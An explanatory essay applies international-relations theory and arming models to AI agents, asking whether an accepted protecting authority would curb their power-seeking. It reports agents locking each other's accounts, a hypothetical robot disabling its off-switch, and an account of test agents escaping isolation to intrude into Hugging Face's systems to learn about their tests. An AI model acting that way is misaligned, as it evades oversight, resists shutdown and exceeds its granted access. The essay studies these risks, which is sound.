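# How legitimate authority might curb power-seeking among many AI agents

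## The ideas from international relations and AI safety that the question combines

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision. Suppose ten agents work for different owners on the same computer network, and nobody protects them. Any agent can lock another out of its accounts, stop its programs or use up computing time the other needs. Each agent therefore has a reason to stock up on spare machines, passwords and money, which would help it survive an attack or strike first. Would the agents gather less power if they all came to accept an authority that kept them safe from one another?

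The question is whether a finding about states also holds for AI agents. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) compared many states and found that those under another state's authority spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than other states. They appear to trade some of their sovereignty, the right to run their own affairs, for protection.

The idea behind the finding goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. As Hurd summarizes him in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hobbes argued that people can leave a dangerous "state of nature" only by handing almost all their powers of self-defence to a central ruler. Realists, a school in international relations, apply this picture to governments. As Grewal recounts in the *Yale Law Journal*, they see each state as struggling for survival and pre-eminence against all the others.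 In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks applies the argument to AI, observing that agents who entrust their defence to a powerful central authority have less reason to seek power. The textbook's argument is based on the likeness between AI agents, states and citizens, not on measurements of AI agents.

### How AI agents meet today

How closely present-day agents resemble the imagined ten depends mostly on who owns them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check line by line. Anthropic ran all the agents, which shared a database and worked under layered safety controls. A single operator can set the rules for the whole team and switch off any agent, so the agents are under an authority from the start.

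AI agents with different owners already trade with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each let an agent buy and sell personal belongings on their behalf for a week. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human intervention. Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, while the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Anthropic says the policy and legal frameworks for such trading do not yet exist.

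Other agents share a workspace or a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists current products in which several people's agents fill one food order, or work in one team channel while each acts for its own user. Agents can also use open venues such as MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents described in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026). The journal's rules place responsibility on the people or organisations that operate the agents.

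According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents currently work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They do badly when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The damage in the opening example is also plausible. 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the same research, reports that more capable agents with conflicting goals were quick to lock accounts and end processes before they had worked out where the conflict came from.

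Making individual agents better behaved would not remove the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that an agent can serve its owner faithfully and still come into conflict with others, because their owners want incompatible things. They distinguish conflict from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. Protection by an authority is mainly relevant to conflict. Agents that share a goal but get in each other's way need better communication, and an authority that rival sellers all trusted could even make it easier for them to fix prices.

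### Anarchy, hierarchy and authority

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above the parties. The political scientist Charles Glaser, writing in GW Research (2011), explains that an anarchic system need not be chaotic; it only lacks an authority that can enforce agreements and prevent the use of force. Six friends choosing a restaurant are in anarchy because none of them may order the others to do anything, but they usually still manage to get dinner. States face a harsher version because, as Hendrycks puts it, a government under attack has no emergency number to call.

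Hierarchy is a relation in which one party has authority over some or all of another's actions. A manager may tell an employee which job to do first but not whom to marry, and that limited right is enough to make a hierarchy. In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) treats hierarchy as a matter of degree and measures it by the number of actions the ruler may regulate. If a dominant state has the right to forbid a weaker one to ally with others, and later also gains the right to call it into a war, the hierarchy between them has grown. The scale starts at full sovereignty, where no outsider has authority over any of a state's actions, and empires are towards the other end.

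Lake also argues that individual relations between states need not be anarchic, even though the system as a whole is anarchic because the world has no government. Similarly, a company that runs an online marketplace could hold authority over what AI agents do there, even though nobody rules all the agents on the internet. Agents could therefore exchange obedience for protection without a world ruler of AI.

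Some scholars use "hierarchy" more broadly. Duck of Minerva's *After Anarchy?* (2025) describes research that covers both relations of legitimate authority and structures of inequality, including those of race, class and gender. Inequality alone does not create the exchange discussed here. An agent can have ten times the computing power of its neighbours without having promised them anything or being owed anything by them.

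Authority is a right to command that those commanded recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A driver who accepts the legislature's authority keeps to 55 because that is the limit, and would have kept to 50 had the legislature picked 50. Philosophers call this reason content-independent because it comes from who gave the order, not from the order's merits. Coercion is the mere ability to force people to comply. A robber with a gun can make someone hand over a wallet, but nobody thinks the robber has a right to it.

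Hurd names three reasons why anyone might obey a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. In practice these mix. People may obey a police officer both because they accept the officer's authority and because they fear arrest. The proportions still matter, because Hurd argues that a system resting mainly on fear needs enormous resources for surveillance and enforcement, and that people comply poorly when they aren't being watched. With AI agents, a permission system can also make a forbidden action impossible, without any command or threat. This may be excellent engineering and may well protect the other agents, but it doesn't show whether the blocked agent accepts anyone's authority.

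An institution is a set of rules together with the means of monitoring and enforcing them. A public library, for example, has loan periods, a catalogue that records who has which book, and fines. The protector is the state or institution that supplies security and order in return for obedience. The subordinate is the state or agent that accepts the protector's authority over some of its actions. The protector hopes to reduce arming, which is spending resources on the ability to harm or resist others instead of on production.

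### Legitimacy in the eyes of agents and in the eyes of people

Legitimacy is acceptance that an authority has the right to rule. Pupils who do their homework because the teacher set it treat the teacher as legitimate. In this sense legitimacy is a belief, and Hurd stresses that the belief doesn't show whether the rule is just. Many philosophers use the word in a more demanding sense, to mean that a ruler's power is in fact justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this normative concept from the descriptive one, which concerns what people believe about a ruler. A bargain of obedience for protection depends on the descriptive kind, because subordinates obey or keep their weapons according to whether they believe in the ruler, even if their judgment is mistaken.

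With AI agents, acceptance matters from both the agents who obey an authority and the people affected by what the agents do, including owners and customers. These two groups can disagree. Members of a price-fixing cartel may accept the ruling of whoever divides up the market, while the customers who pay the higher prices would not. The people affected may also accept a rule that those who are supposed to obey it do not, as with a speed limit that most residents voted for and most drivers ignore.

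Törnberg describes a case in which agents organised themselves without human authorisation. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents took part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked. The agents had conventions but no ruler, so the case does not test legitimacy among them, but it does show that agents can build a working order that serves the wrong ends. Törnberg concludes that humans must keep authority over the purposes of such populations, and that this authority must be accountable to those affected.

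It is less obvious what it means for an agent to accept an authority. Hurd has the same difficulty with states. He assumes that a state can "feel" the pull of a legitimate rule, but admits that this is contentious and that nobody can look inside an actor to settle why it complied. For AI agents, acceptance can be defined by conduct. An agent accepts an authority, in a thin sense, if it obeys when it is not monitored and follows rules because they come from that authority, so that its behaviour changes when the authority changes a rule. Neither test requires a view on whether the agent has beliefs or feelings. But a developer could train an agent to obey a certain source, and the agent would then pass both tests without ever having received protection from anyone, so its obedience, though real, would not be evidence that the exchange works.

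### Power-seeking for security and power-seeking for a task

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence because they help with many different goals. A student who saves money before deciding what to spend it on is doing it on a small scale. Hendrycks offers a way to put a number on the power that an agent has. Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and let *s* be the situation it is in. Its prospective power is

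$$\text{Power}(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^{t}\,|I(s_t)|\right]$$

where *I*(*s*ₜ) is the agent's impact in the situation it reaches at step *t*, in whatever unit one cares about, such as money or energy. The factor γ sets how much later impact counts against present impact, and 𝔼 averages over the courses that events might take, weighted by how likely they are. The vertical bars remove the sign, so harm counts as much as help. Two agents can get the same score for quite different reasons, however, and for a would-be protector the reasons matter a good deal.

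Power-seeking is security-driven when an agent seeks power for protection against other agents, and task-driven when it seeks power to do an assigned task or reach a goal better, whether or not anyone threatens it. For example, a shopkeeper might buy a steel shutter to keep out burglars and a bigger van to handle her orders. Good policing might make the shutter unnecessary, but she would still want the van for her orders.

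Hendrycks discusses both motives. One is that power helps with a task. An assistant that steals its user's passwords to finish more errands is seeking power for this reason, and it could do so even if it had no rivals. Hendrycks does not think such behaviour is inevitable. He argues that it is close to a tautology to say power helps with most goals, and that the useful question is whether seeking it is worth the trouble. A household robot sent out for milk would do better to fetch the milk than to get rich first. The other motive comes from an agent's surroundings. Even agents with modest goals may come under pressure to compete for power under certain conditions, chiefly that they aim to survive and have no higher authority to protect them.

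The mix of the two motives limits what protection can do. Suppose each of the ten agents holds 100 servers, 40 as spares in case a rival attacks and 60 for its work. A protector whom all ten trusted completely could make at most 40 of each agent's servers unnecessary. If each agent had only 5 spares, even a perfect protector would change very little. The agents also might not give up the spare servers. Lake expects protected states to move what they save on defence to other uses, and an agent could likewise put its 40 idle servers to work on its task. It would then be arming less but holding as much as before. The finding about states concerns the share of the economy that goes to defence, so it supports at most a prediction about arming, and the total power in the agents' hands might not fall.

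Glaser, in the GW Research article, draws a similar distinction between states that want only security and "greedy" states that want to change the status quo. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that the two call for different policies. The standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, but with an insecure state policymakers must reckon with the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safe make another less safe. The parallel with AI agents is loose, because an agent pursuing a task need not want anything its neighbours have. The most important similarity is that reassurance removes a motive only when that motive is fear. The motives are probably also hard to tell apart in both settings, because a state preparing to defend itself can look just like one preparing to attack, and a spare server looks the same whatever the agent wants it for.

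An authority can still act against task-driven power-seeking by setting quotas, revoking access and punishing theft. Hendrycks notes that the threat of retaliation can make a grab for power irrational. But these measures work as deterrents do, by making power harder or riskier to gain, rather than by removing the need for it. We can therefore infer little about how well quotas and penalties would work on agents from evidence that protected states arm less.

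One kind of behaviour is hard to assign to either of the two motives. Hendrycks describes a robot told to make coffee that disables its off-switch, since it cannot make coffee once it is turned off. This looks like self-defence, but no other agent threatens the robot, and its purpose is to make coffee. A protector that kept the peace among such robots would leave each with the same reason to disable its switch. Protection could remove that reason only by shielding the robots from their own owners, and few owners would regard a protector that did this as legitimate.

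## Why agents without a protector compete for power

An agent that wants nothing from its neighbours may still have good reason to arm against them. Structural realism, an influential school in international relations, explains why this happens among states. Older realists such as Hans Morgenthau often attributed conflict to a human lust for power, whereas structural realists attribute it to the situation that states are in. Tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought wars, as Waltz observes in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, so no particular form of government or belief can be the whole cause. AI agents have no human nature, but the theory might still apply to them because they can end up in much the same situation as states.

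### The five premises and the security dilemma

Two neighbouring states, A and B, have no authority above them, so if B invades, A has to save itself or find allies. A wants above all to survive, because it can't pursue any other aim once B has destroyed it. B has weapons that could do A serious harm. A is rational and looks years ahead, but it can't be sure what B intends. One state's defensive doctrine can look like an offensive threat to another, according to an Oxford University Press study guide to the theory.

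A would be sensible to buy tanks, but it would have much less reason to if any one of the five premises were false. If a reliable police force had authority over both states, A could call on it for protection. If A did not care about its survival, or B had no weapons, the tanks would be a waste of money. If A never thought beyond next week, it would not pay now for safety in ten years. And if A could be certain that B had no plan to attack, it could spend the money on schools instead.

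Once A has its tanks, B in turn can't tell whether they are for defence, so it buys some too, and A takes this as proof that it was right to worry. This is the security dilemma. Waltz finds it in alliances as well, where a bloc that recruits members for its own defence alarms the opposing bloc. Some states may want power for its own sake, but Waltz argues that fierce competition would arise even if every state sought only safety.

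Structural realists disagree about whether their theory needs to assume that states are rational. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, points out that Waltz rejects this assumption and relies on selection instead. In Waltz's view, states often behave foolishly, but those that follow successful practices tend to rise while the others fall behind. This version may suit AI agents better than the one that assumes rationality, because it would not require any agent to plan for its survival, only that agents that neglect their defences disappear more often than those that don't.

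### How much power is enough

Once A accepts that it needs some power, it has to decide whether to stop at some point or keep going until it dominates everyone else. Waltz thinks sensible leaders want an "appropriate amount". A state that is too weak may invite an attack, while one that is too strong frightens others into building up their arms and joining forces against it. Structural realists call both responses balancing.

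Mearsheimer, the best-known critic of this position, holds that only predominance makes a state secure. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* gives two reasons for this view. A state can't know how large a lead over its neighbours would make it safe, and it can't predict what its rivals will be capable of in ten or twenty years. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* presents the dispute as being over whether states settle for enough power ("satisfice") or try to get as much as they can.

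History partly supports both Waltz and Mearsheimer. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions and failed, as Waltz would expect. Mearsheimer objects that a theory treating such attempts as foolish can't explain why great powers keep making them. Aggression has also sometimes succeeded. Prussia under Bismarck started three wars between 1864 and 1870 and became a larger and stronger Germany, which Mearsheimer regards as good strategy.

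Even if bids for dominance usually fail, we shouldn't assume that no AI agent will make one. Much probably depends on what Hendrycks calls the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with resisting attack. If a program can lock a rival out of its accounts in a second and the rival needs a week to recover, a modest reserve of spare servers gives little protection, and striking first becomes more attractive. A modest reserve may well be enough if recovery takes a minute. An agent that overestimates its chances may also attack even when the defenders are stronger.

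### Whether the premises hold for AI agents

Hendrycks carries the five premises over to AI agents, with the caveat that they may not hold at all times. The most important one for a would-be protector is the absence of a higher authority, and he describes four situations in which an agent might lack one:

- The agent runs outside the control of any company or government. It may have no rights, and it is responsible for its own security.
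- The agent works for criminals. It can't go to the authorities without putting itself at risk, so it gathers power for itself, much as crime syndicates do.
- The agent's protection collapses. A competitor might destroy the company that runs it, or a world war or an extremely lethal pandemic might leave nobody able to protect it.
- The agent advises political leaders or helps to run armed forces. It then seeks power for the same reasons that states do.

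The agent without an owner is the clearest case of an agent without a protector. The agent whose company collapses may become another, because Hendrycks imagines such agents breaking out of their servers, spreading across the internet and defending themselves there. The criminal's agent fits less well, because an authority exists but the agent is hiding from it, and better policing would give it more reason to hide. The military agent serves a state that itself lacks a protector. Even if an institution kept perfect peace among AI agents, the state would be as exposed as before, and its agent would keep gathering power for it.

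None of the four describes an ordinary commercial agent, whose owner can call the police or sue. The premise holds only partly for such agents. A court might award damages to the owner of a hijacked agent a year later, but it can't stop the hijacking while it happens, and an agent that works in seconds may have to rely on itself until help comes.

The robot that disables its off-switch values survival because it must stay on to make coffee. Hendrycks also argues that agents that preserve themselves and spread their goals will become more common over time, even if most agents start out with no interest in survival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) likewise warns that natural selection among AIs may produce selfish traits. The strength of this pressure depends on who selects the agents. As long as owners decide which agents to copy, useful agents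 will spread, and an agent that resists being switched off is not very useful to its owner. But owners who compete with one another may prefer aggressive agents because, as Hendrycks notes, companies that refuse to use power-seeking AI could lose out to companies that use it.

An agent can also have good reason to shut itself down. Hendrycks imagines an AI that detects an intruder while guarding a sensitive database on the server it runs on. Shutting down the server, and itself with it, may be its best move, especially if it expects its operators to understand why and restart it. The agent can take this risk because it trusts someone else to look after it.

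The capacity to do harm is the easiest premise to accept. Hackers can destroy an AI system, and AI agents have already locked accounts and ended processes in conflicts with one another. The premise that agents have long-term goals is true of some agents but not others. Developers often give agents such goals, and some owners will presumably ask an agent to earn as much money as possible by any means. But an agent that books a flight and then stops has no use for a stockpile of resources, even in dangerous surroundings.

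Agents might eventually be less uncertain than states about each other's intentions. Hendrycks suggests that research on transparency could let AIs verify each other's intentions, and that research on control could let them commit credibly not to attack. No state can open up its government for inspection in this way. If this research succeeded, agents without a protector could have much less to fear from each other. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, accepts that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it was about have changed. Developers could therefore use the list of premises to find conditions to change, and a protector would be only one way to change them.

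### An arming model without a protector

Economists use "guns versus butter" models to study how much agents would arm themselves if nobody protected them. Each party in these models divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them. The model below applies equally to states and to AI agents.

There are *n* agents, each with 100 units of resources. Agent *i* puts *x*ᵢ units into arms and the other 100 − *x*ᵢ into production, and each unit put into production yields one unit of output. All the output goes into a common pool, which the agents divide in proportion to their arms. An agent with a tenth of all the arms gets a tenth of the pool. If *X* stands for the total amount of arms, the pool contains 100*n* − *X* units, and agent *i* receives

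$$U_i = \frac{x_i}{X}\,(100n - X) = 100n\,\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i$$

Each agent chooses the amount of arms that gives it the most, taking the choices of the others as fixed. At the best choice, one more small unit of arms makes no difference to what the agent receives, so the derivative is zero:

$$100n\,\frac{X - x_i}{X^2} - 1 = 0$$

Since the agents are identical, look for an outcome in which they all choose the same amount *x*. Then *X* = *nx*, and the condition becomes

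$$\frac{100(n-1)}{nx} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Each agent is left with 100 − *x* = 100/*n* units to consume. If no agent armed and they shared the pool equally, each would have 100.

| Number of agents | Arms per agent | Consumption per agent | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

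In the last column, total output stays at 100 even though every newcomer brings 100 units of resources, because the extra arming uses up everything the newcomer could have added.

Arming rises with the number of agents because each agent bears a smaller share of the lost production. When an agent moves one unit from production to arms, the pool shrinks by one unit, but the agent loses only its own share of that unit. That share is half with two agents and a tenth with ten.

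No agent gains by disarming alone. Suppose ten agents each hold 90 units of arms, and one of them cuts its arms to 45. The pool grows from 100 units to 145, but the agent's share falls from 10 per cent to about 5, so it ends up with 7.6 units instead of 10. A general agreement to disarm would give every agent ten times as much as the arms race does, but it would not last without enforcement. If all ten agents held no arms, an agent that put a single unit into arms could take the whole pool of 999.

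These agents arm even though they know everything about each other, so an arms race doesn't require uncertainty when everyone's output can be seized. It also doesn't matter whether the agents are greedy or afraid, because they need arms both to keep their own output and to take others', and each unit of arms serves both purposes.

### What the model assumes

The agents in the model are identical, choose once and can't make binding agreements. Their arms are useful only for fighting, fighting destroys nothing, and all output can be seized. Hardly any state spends close to half its output on arms, so at least some of these assumptions must be badly wrong for states, and they may be wrong for AI agents too.

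The most important assumption is probably what the agents are fighting over. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares the arming model with one in which agents compete for a prize of fixed size. In the arming model, each agent's fighting effort rises towards a ceiling as the group grows. With a fixed prize, each agent's effort falls because its expected share shrinks. If the prize is worth 100 units, two agents spend 25 each and ten agents spend 9 each. The total spent still rises from 50 to 90, and each agent's expected share minus its spending drops from 25 units to 1. Agents that compete for a fixed block of computing time are closer to the fixed-prize model, while agents that can steal each other's earnings are closer to the arming model.

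It also matters how reliably the better-armed agent wins. Hausken includes a number *m*, called decisiveness, which is the power to which each agent raises its arms before they divide the pool. The table uses *m* = 1. In general the solution is

$$x = 100\,\frac{m(n-1)}{1 + m(n-1)}$$

With ten agents and *m* = 0.1, each agent would put about 47 units into arms instead of 90, because extra arms would bring only a slightly larger share. Better shared defences against cyberattack, which Hendrycks recommends to discourage bids for dominance, might also reduce ordinary arming in this way.

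Other changes can alter the results more drastically. Hirshleifer showed that contests work out quite differently when success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. With ratios, an unarmed agent loses everything to a rival with one bullet, which is a rather extreme assumption. Eggert and a co-author let the number of agents affect how productive they are, and found that each agent's welfare may first rise and then fall as the group grows. This could easily apply to AI agents that specialise and trade. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) examines when two parties who can fight over only part of their output would choose an unarmed peace over war. If agents' earnings are partly safe, each has less to defend and less to steal from others.

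So we shouldn't expect ten real agents to spend 90 per cent of their resources on arms. But the model does show that ordinary self-interest can be enough to cause an arms race that leaves everyone poorer. Such losses are serious in human economies too. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that conflict costs considerably more than the deadweight losses economists traditionally estimate, such as those from taxes and monopolies.

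The number of parties may affect arming and war differently. Waltz, writing during the Cold War, thought a world with two great powers was safer than a world with several. Two rivals watch each other closely and may overreact, which at worst leads to unnecessary arms and limited wars. Among several powers, it is less clear who threatens whom, and a miscalculation can cause a major war. Two AI agents might therefore waste a lot of resources on arms and still be less likely to fight than a group of ten.

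### Whether agents would seek power without any rivals

A better-known argument for expecting agents to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some things, such as money and continued operation, would help with such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Agents that sought power for this reason would do so to accomplish their tasks, not to guard against rivals, so protection would not remove the motive.

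One objection is that power is often not worth the effort of getting it, as it would not be for the robot sent out for milk. This is convincing for small tasks and large amounts of power, but less so when the power is easy to get, as a few more servers may be for a capable agent with a company credit card.

Another objection is that other agents would retaliate. Hendrycks notes that a community of agents may cooperate to stop any member that seeks too much power, and that growing intelligence need not make a takeover easier, because the other agents grow more intelligent too. This is a good reason to doubt that one agent would dominate the rest, but not to expect little arming, since the others need power of their own to retaliate. When ten agents hold 90 units of arms each, none dominates the others, but nine-tenths of the resources still go to waste.

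Several researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically, but Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that they have proved much less than the argument from instrumental convergence needs. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first claim does not imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim is much stronger still, and he thinks the theorems fail to support it.

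The most detailed theorem he examines is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Only the rooms lead to further choices. Turner and colleagues prove that if the rewards are rearranged among the different states, the agent does better under most arrangements by keeping its options open. The intuition is that if a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, and shutting down opens only one of them, the agent has a better chance of finding the prize by staying on.

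Thorstad replies that developers do not hand out rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but we can't infer from this what a decent person will do. He also imagines replacing the example's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland contains more options than either room, so by the same reasoning most agents should prefer to go there. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is just another way of being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Otherwise, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

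Another theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, shows that an agent allocating resources among regions of the universe will strip any region it doesn't care about whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and says he treats coffee beans the same way. But developers would presumably make the agent care a good deal about the region where people live. He adds that such models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to appreciate the reasons against doing so.

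One reply comes from Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, who conjectured in 2022 that different rewards would train different internal goals into advanced agents. If so, the results might extend to those agents. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they have proved. But he does not claim to have refuted the less formal arguments for power-seeking, and he suggests that future work might draw on them.

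His criticism also only partly weakens the argument from anarchy, because an arms race can start without any agent wanting control over humanity. Each agent need only want somewhat more protection than its neighbours have. His point about values does apply, however. Ten agents that cared enough about each other's owners would not spend 90 units each on arms, and developers have some say in what agents care about. But everyone's agents would have to be this considerate. In the model, nine peaceful agents with no arms lose everything to a tenth that buys a single unit, so the nine have to arm as well unless somebody protects them.

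Evidence of resource-seeking in actual systems is easier to find than evidence of fear. Agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek learned to rearrange objects into barriers and to stop their opponents from moving them. Hendrycks gives this as an example of agents seeking power in pursuit of a goal, though the game rewarded winning, so it was a sensible way to play. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems was more worrying, because current models took access that nobody had given them. But they were looking for information about their tests, and a promise of protection from other agents would not have given them much reason to stop.

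## How obedience is exchanged for protection, and what legitimacy adds

In the arming model, ten unprotected agents each put 90 of their 100 units into arms, and none of them can safely stop alone. A protector could change that, but only if the agents have a reason to obey it and it has a reason to keep protecting them. Lake has a theory of how states can develop both reasons without any law above them.

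### Authority without a law behind it

Much everyday authority comes with an office. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, an action-film actor who became governor of California by winning a recall election. Californians owed him obedience before he had shown he could keep order, because the office already existed and the law gave its powers to whoever won. Scholars who recognise only this "formal-legal" kind of authority must conclude that no state has authority over another, since no law above states could confer it.

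Lake thinks authority can also grow out of an exchange, and he calls this kind relational. It begins when a strong state supplies a weaker one with order. Following the scholar Hedley Bull, he takes order to mean that people are reasonably safe from violence, that nobody constantly challenges their property, and that they can expect others to keep promises. The weaker state values this enough to obey the commands the strong state must give to maintain it. Both then come to believe that the strong state has a right to give these commands and to punish disobedience, and that the weaker state has a duty to obey.

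The arrangement lasts only while both sides keep to it. Subordinates withdraw their recognition from a protector that stops coming to their aid, and a protector gets nothing in return for helping subordinates who stop obeying. Similarly, a company that runs a marketplace for AI agents might restore hijacked accounts and freeze those of the attackers, while the agents obey its limits on how many spare machines they can hold. If the company became slow to restore accounts, the agents would have good reason to accumulate spare machines again.

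Obedience can be burdensome. Nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars, although they contributed few or no resources. Lake interprets this as subordinates obeying in return for protection. But a small state might also declare war because it is afraid to refuse, so the behaviour fits the theory without proving it. The same is true of his finding that protected states spend less on defence.

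The right to punish depends on the subordinates as a group, because a protector can discipline one of them much more easily when the others support it. After Cuba rejected American leadership, the Organization of American States voted in 1964 to cut diplomatic relations with it and stop all trade except in food and medicine. Agents on a marketplace could similarly refuse to deal with any agent the operator had banned.

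An agent can accept a protector without giving it control over everything the agent does. Lake measures hierarchy by the number of actions the protector may regulate. Among states, a sphere of influence ranks low on this scale, because the dominant state mainly forbids its subordinates to ally with rival powers. A protectorate covers security policy more broadly. Counting actions is a crude measure, since it gives the right to choose an agent's file format the same weight as the right to switch the agent off. But it helps show how little authority a protector of AI agents might need. To reduce arming, the protector would have to forbid attacks, limit stockpiles and carry out inspections, but it could leave prices and tasks to the owners.

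It also matters who accepts the bargain. In the 2009 article, the dominant state makes its exchange with the citizens of the subordinate state. In *Indirect Rule*, Lake describes a narrower arrangement, in which a dominant state supports an allied group inside a client state and the group adopts the policies the dominant state prefers. He documents anti-Americanism as one of the costs. A government can therefore accept a protector that many of its people resent. Similarly, an agent's owner could accept a protector that the agent's customers would reject.

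### The arming model with a protector

Suppose a protector makes a share *s* of each agent's output safe from the other agents. The rest still goes into the common pool, which the agents divide in proportion to their arms. Agent *i* now receives

$$U_i = s(100 - x_i) + (1-s)\,\frac{x_i}{X}\,(100n - X)$$

The first term is the output that the agent keeps whatever happens, and the second is what it takes from the pool. Multiplying out gives

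$$U_i = 100s - x_i + (1-s)\,100n\,\frac{x_i}{X}$$

As before, the agent arms until one more small unit makes no difference to what it receives:

$$(1-s)\,100n\,\frac{X - x_i}{X^2} = 1$$

When all the agents choose the same amount, *X* = *nx*, and the solution is

$$x = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)(1-s)$$

Agents reduce their arms in proportion to the output that the protector makes safe, because they have less to win or lose by fighting. With ten agents and *s* = 0.8, each agent cuts its arms from 90 units to 18 and produces 82 units. The agents are identical, so each takes as much out of the pool as it puts in, and its consumption rises from 10 units to 82.

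These numbers assume that the agents trust the protector completely. Suppose each agent thinks the protection will hold with probability *q*, and that if it fails, the others can seize all the agent's output. The agent has to choose its arms before it finds out whether the protection will hold. It expects a share *qs* of its output to be safe, so *qs* replaces *s* in the formula. With *q* = 0.5, each agent holds 54 units of arms, three times as many as it would if it trusted the protector completely.

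| Belief that the protection will hold (*q*) | Arms per agent | Consumption before any levy | Highest levy worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 82 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 25.2 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 46 | 36 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

An agent might therefore accept an authority and obey its rules but still stockpile because it isn't sure that help will come. The authority could easily mistake the stockpiling for ambition.

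A protector may also want to leave some doubt about whether it will help, because a subordinate that could count on rescue might behave recklessly. Lake points out that dominant states avoid completely binding promises of defence for this reason. The model leaves out this risk, since its agents never start a quarrel at someone else's expense. If real agents did, the best *q* could be somewhat below 1, and the agents would hold more arms than they do in the model.

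### How much the agents would pay

Suppose the protector takes a fixed levy from each agent in return for protection. The agent owes the same amount however it divides its resources, so the levy does not affect how much it arms. An agent that consumes 82 units under the protector and 10 without one would give up as many as 72 units rather than return to general anarchy. In general, the highest acceptable levy is 100(1 − 1/*n*)*qs*, which equals the amount by which protection reduces the agent's arming.

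Any levy between 0 and 72 leaves the agents better off than anarchy, and the model doesn't determine which one they will pay. If the protector charges 5, the agents keep nearly all the benefit of peace. If it charges 70, they have 12 units each instead of 10, and the protector has almost everything else. They would be right to accept even that if anarchy were the only alternative, so a protector without competitors can exploit them heavily.

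The limit of 72 applies only if the bargain collapses for everyone at once, because an agent that leaves alone can get much more than 10 units. Suppose nine agents stay under protection with 18 units of arms each, while the tenth gives up protection. It does best by putting about 96 units into arms and living off what it can seize from the still-exposed fifth of its neighbours' output. This brings it about 56 units, so it would rather leave than pay a levy above about 26. The protector can charge more only if it punishes agents that leave or if the neighbours arm against them.

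A similar problem arises among states. Regional order often benefits countries that have not accepted another state's authority, and Lake notes that these countries have little reason to give up sovereignty for benefits they already receive. A dominant state can respond by threatening to side with its subordinates in any dispute. It can also use force, but then the exchange is hardly voluntary.

The protector also has costs. Lake argues that protection has large economies of scale, because a state that has paid for a navy and a foreign base can protect a second country nearby cheaply. Suppose protection costs 300 units to set up and 5 more for each agent. With ten agents, the cost is 35 each, well below the 72 that protection is worth to each of them. With two agents, the cost is 155 each, but protection is worth only 40 to each. Protecting software probably has similar economies of scale,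 since a system that detects hijacked accounts costs a lot to build and relatively little to extend to one more account. One large protector would then be cheaper than several small ones, but the agents would have nowhere else to go if it raised its levy.

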